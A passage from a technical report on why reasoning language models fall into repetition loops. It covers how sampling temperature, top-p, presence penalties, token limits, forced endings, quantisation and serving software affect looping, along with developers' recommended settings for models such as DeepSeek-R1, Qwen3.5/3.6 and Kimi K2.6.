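The OpenThinker3 students still wrote longer responses than their teacher at those temperatures. In the star graph, a high temperature shortened walks to about the teacher's length when the learning errors were small, but not when the model had failed to learn which branch to take. The OpenThinker3 results look more like the second case, though a weaker model may also write more because it needs to try more approaches.

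Pipis and colleagues would like temperature to control how much a model explores, without users having to raise it to prevent loops. QwQ-32B came fairly close to that on the AIME, where it seldom looped even under greedy decoding, which involves no randomness.

On LoopBench, Duan and colleagues found that numerical loops persisted at a temperature of 1. Temperature has less effect once a loop is well under way, because the repeated tokens are then so probable. Suppose a 50-token sentence repeats and each token has only one alternative. The table shows the chance that sampling changes at least one token in the next repeat, with top-p off:

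| Probability of each repeated token at temperature 1 | Chance of a change at temperature 0.6 | Chance of a change at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 72% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 2.3% | 39% |
| 0.9999 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

Early in a loop, a model is much more likely to escape at a temperature of 1 than at 0.6. In the last row, neither temperature helps much. Even after a token changes, the model can return to the same sentence a few words later.

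### DeepSeek's settings for R1

The *DeepSeek-R1* model card recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, preferably 0.6, to prevent "endless repetitions or incoherent outputs". A lower temperature encourages repetition, and a higher one makes the text less coherent. The card also lists endless repetition, poor readability and language mixing as problems with R1-Zero. It does not report how often R1-Zero repeated itself or at what temperature, so it does not establish whether RL caused the repetition.

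DeepSeek avoided greedy decoding in its evaluations, which led to more repetition and made scores vary considerably between versions of a model. For benchmarks that required sampling, it used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, generated 64 responses to each question and reported the average accuracy.

The choice between greedy decoding and sampling can change a model's score a lot. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B looped in 37% of its greedy responses to the 2024 and 2025 AIME, so its greedy accuracy could hardly have been much higher than 63%. DeepSeek reports 72.6% with sampling on the 2024 problems. The two figures cover different sets of problems, but greedy scores seem to depend partly on how often a model loops.

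Sampling makes a single benchmark run noisier, but averaging repeated runs reduces the noise. Kimi's *Best Practices for Benchmarking*, a guide from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, advises running a 30-problem AIME 32 times, which produces 960 responses. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, random variation gives the score from one run a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Averaging 32 runs reduces it to 1.3. Because 30 problems is a small sample, a different 30 could still give quite a different score.

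Greedy decoding is useful for studying loops because it exposes tendencies that sampling hides. But its looping rates do not predict how often users will see loops at a developer's recommended settings.

### What developers recommend for newer models

The recommended temperature for most of the newer models is 1. Moonshot's guide gives this value for Kimi K2.6. FriendliAI, a company that hosts open models, reproduces DeepSeek's advice for the August 2026 version of V4 Pro in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* and Qwen's advice for Qwen3.6-27B in *Qwen3.6 Highlights*. Unsloth, a company that makes software for running and fine-tuning models, gives settings for Moonshot's newer model in its guide *Kimi K3*.

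| Model | Date | Temperature | Top-p | Presence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 0.5–0.7 | 0.95 (in DeepSeek's tests) | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking, general tasks | February 2026 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking, precise coding | February 2026 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking, general tasks | 2026 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2026 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0 |
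| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 1.0 | 0.95, or 1.0 for agentic tasks | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | August 2026 | 1.0 | 1.0, or 0.95 for agentic tasks | – |

Google gives similar advice in its developer guide to Gemini 3, which came out in late 2025. It recommends keeping the default temperature of 1 and warns that lowering it may cause looping or worse performance.

Kimi's *Model Parameter Reference* lists a default temperature of 0 for the older moonshot-v1 series, 0.6 for Kimi K2 and 1 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Users of Moonshot's API cannot change the temperature, top-p or penalties for K2.6. This prevents them from causing loops with a low temperature, but also from testing the model with greedy decoding through that API.

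Advice on top-p is less consistent. For agentic tasks, where a model calls tools over many steps, DeepSeek recommends lowering top-p from 1 to 0.95, while Unsloth, in its guide to Kimi K3, recommends raising it from 0.95 to 1. The best value may depend on the model, or the difference may be too small to matter.

Qwen's presence penalty also varies by model and task. For general tasks, it is 1.5 on Qwen3.5-9B and 0 on Qwen3.6-27B, which is newer and three times as large. Either difference could explain the change. For precise coding, Qwen sets the penalty to 0 even on the smaller model. That makes sense because programs have to repeat names and symbols, though the card doesn't give this reason.

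Some of the published advice contradicts itself. In *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, PhilippeEiffel pointed out that the card for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gives two different sets of values for reasoning tasks with thinking off. The Qwen3.5-9B card has the same problem, with one part giving a top-p of 0.95, a top-k of 20 and a presence penalty of 1.5, and another giving 1, 40 and 2. These recommendations also come without looping rates, so users cannot tell how much each setting affects looping.

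### What more randomness costs

Incoherent text is a problem in training as well as in use. DeepSeek sampled R1's rollouts at a temperature of 1 in the first RL stage but lowered it to 0.7 in the second, which lasted 1,700 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* states that higher temperatures in the second stage led to incoherent text, but does not explain why the first stage could use one. The second stage's broader prompts and rewards may have contributed.

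More varied rollouts can also speed up language drift. During Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's training in Ukrainian, a rollout temperature of 0.8 preserved most of the Ukrainian but somewhat reduced accuracy.

The two faults can therefore require opposite settings, since a low temperature makes loops more likely and a high one makes stray foreign words more likely. For this reason, Li and colleagues suspected that greedy decoding hid much of R1-Zero's language mixing. A developer who measures language mixing only under greedy decoding, or looping only at a temperature of 1, will probably underestimate the fault.

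RL can correct only the loops that appear in its rollouts, so a model is safest at the temperature used in training. That could be one reason developers now favour a temperature of 1, but none of the guides in the table explains the choice.

### Token limits

A token limit stops a loop but does not produce an answer. Qwen recommends allowing 32,768 tokens of output for most questions to Qwen3.5-9B and 81,920 for hard mathematics and programming contests. *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide from the makers of the widely used serving program vLLM, says the model's highest reasoning setting needs room for 393,216 tokens, including the prompt, to avoid cutting responses off.

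A default token limit can be much too low for such traces. Moonshot recommends about 96,000 tokens for Kimi K2.6 on the 2026 AIME, but its API defaults to 32,768, about a third of that. If someone runs the test with the default, any trace that the limit cuts off counts as a wrong answer, even if the reasoning was sound.

Raising the token limit helps only if the unfinished traces were still making progress. In greedy coding tests by Twist and colleagues, 94% of the responses cut off mid-trace contained a loop. If 100 such responses each got another 32,000 tokens, loops could use up about 3 million tokens, and only six responses would have a good chance of finishing. At a higher temperature, loops should make up a smaller share of the unfinished traces, so a higher limit should help more often.

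Agentic tasks can have separate token limits for each step and for the whole task. Moonshot recommends about 48,000 tokens per step and 256,000 in total for many of these tasks. A step that loops then uses less than a fifth of the total, so the model may still be able to continue. The per-step limit does not help when the model repeats the same short action over many steps.

### Forced endings

A program can also end the reasoning early by inserting the marker that closes the reasoning trace, sometimes after a sentence that tells the model to conclude. The model then answers from what it has written so far. How much accuracy this loses depends on what the model has already worked out. The Phi-4 reasoning models often get stuck after finding an answer, so stopping them at that point should lose little accuracy. OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck on the letter-pair problem before finding the key restriction,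 so a forced answer would have been a guess.

Most results so far come from favourable cases. Marjanović and colleagues imposed cutoffs on R1 with little loss of accuracy, but tested them only on grade-school problems. Duan and colleagues got most looping traces to finish but did not show whether the answers were correct.

A fixed cutoff also affects traces that are long for a good reason. Suppose, in an invented example, that 50 of 1,000 responses loop and another 100 need more tokens than the cutoff allows. If forcing an answer rescues 20% of the loops, it adds 10 correct answers. If it also lowers accuracy on the other 100 from 60% to 30%, it loses 30. This is why it is better to force an ending only when a detector finds repetition, though a detector with many false alarms would still lose some of those correct answers.

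### Loops caused by the serving software

The way a model is run can also make it repeat itself. The program may ignore a setting or format the prompt wrongly. Quantisation, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, slightly changes the logits. The resulting loops can look exactly like ones caused by training, so finding the cause requires changing one thing at a time.

The easiest thing to check is whether the program uses the settings it receives. Qwen warns that programs differ in which settings they support. To test a presence penalty, one can run the same prompt under greedy decoding with a penalty of 0 and then of 2. If the two responses are long and identical, the program is probably ignoring the penalty.

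AI Productivity's *Qwen 3.5 Models Have Known Issues in Ollama and LM Studio* summarizes a March 2026 Reddit post about Qwen3.5 models whose reasoning never reached an answer in Ollama and LM Studio, two programs for running models on personal computers. The poster blamed this partly on Ollama's lack of support for the presence penalty. This is an anecdote, and it doesn't show whether the model would have stopped with the penalty on. Even if it had, the penalty would only have suppressed a tendency to loop that came from the model.

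DeepSeek slightly changed the configuration and tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens) of the models it distilled from R1, and it asks users in the *DeepSeek-R1* card to use its versions. Using the files from the original Qwen or Llama model instead could cause a fault that the distilled model doesn't have.

Multi-turn conversations add another source of error. Qwen advises leaving earlier reasoning traces out of the conversation history. According to Moonshot's guide, however, Kimi models need the earlier reasoning and may go wrong without it. A program that handles both models the same way will go against one developer's advice.

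To test for a quantisation fault, one can run the original and quantised weights in the same program, with the same prompts and settings, and compare their looping rates over many responses. A single pair of responses is weak evidence, because a tiny change in one logit can alter the rest of a long trace. If quantisation doubled the looping rate from 5% to 10%, about 430 responses from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

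A more direct test is to cut a looping trace just before the repetition starts and sample continuations from both versions, as Pipis and colleagues did with a student model and its teacher. If only the quantised version keeps falling into the loop, quantisation is the likely cause. If both do, the problem probably lies in the model or in the text before the cut. Cutting the trace deep inside the loop is less informative, because even a good model tends to continue a repetition that is already long.

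One can test the order of the sampling steps in a similar way. At a temperature of 1, swapping temperature and top-p has no effect. If two programs differ at 0.6 but agree at 1, the order is a plausible cause. The penalties should be off for this test, because programs can also differ in whether they count prompt tokens as already used.

A response can be unfinished because the connection broke, not because the model looped. Moonshot warns that this may happen during long responses when the program waits for the complete text instead of streaming it. The company also reports that some outside services run its models with noticeably lower accuracy, and it recommends its own API for benchmarks. Moonshot has an interest in saying this because it sells access to that API, but the claim is easy to check by comparing the services.

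Forum reports rarely include enough of these comparisons. In *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (and FP8) has landed*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, one user describes endless repetition in several versions of the 35B model. The model would write a large file, reject it and start again, or call the same tool with the same inputs dozens of times. The user tried many settings and found that the most stable were a temperature of 0.4 and a repetition penalty of 1.1, but the repetition came back at around 30,000 tokens of context.

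The fault appeared in three number formats (FP8, INT4 and NVFP4) and in every version of vLLM that the user tried, so it is unlikely to come from a single format or release. But all three formats are quantised, and the user does not mention trying the original weights or a different serving program. The fault could therefore be in the model, in quantisation generally or in the way vLLM runs this model.
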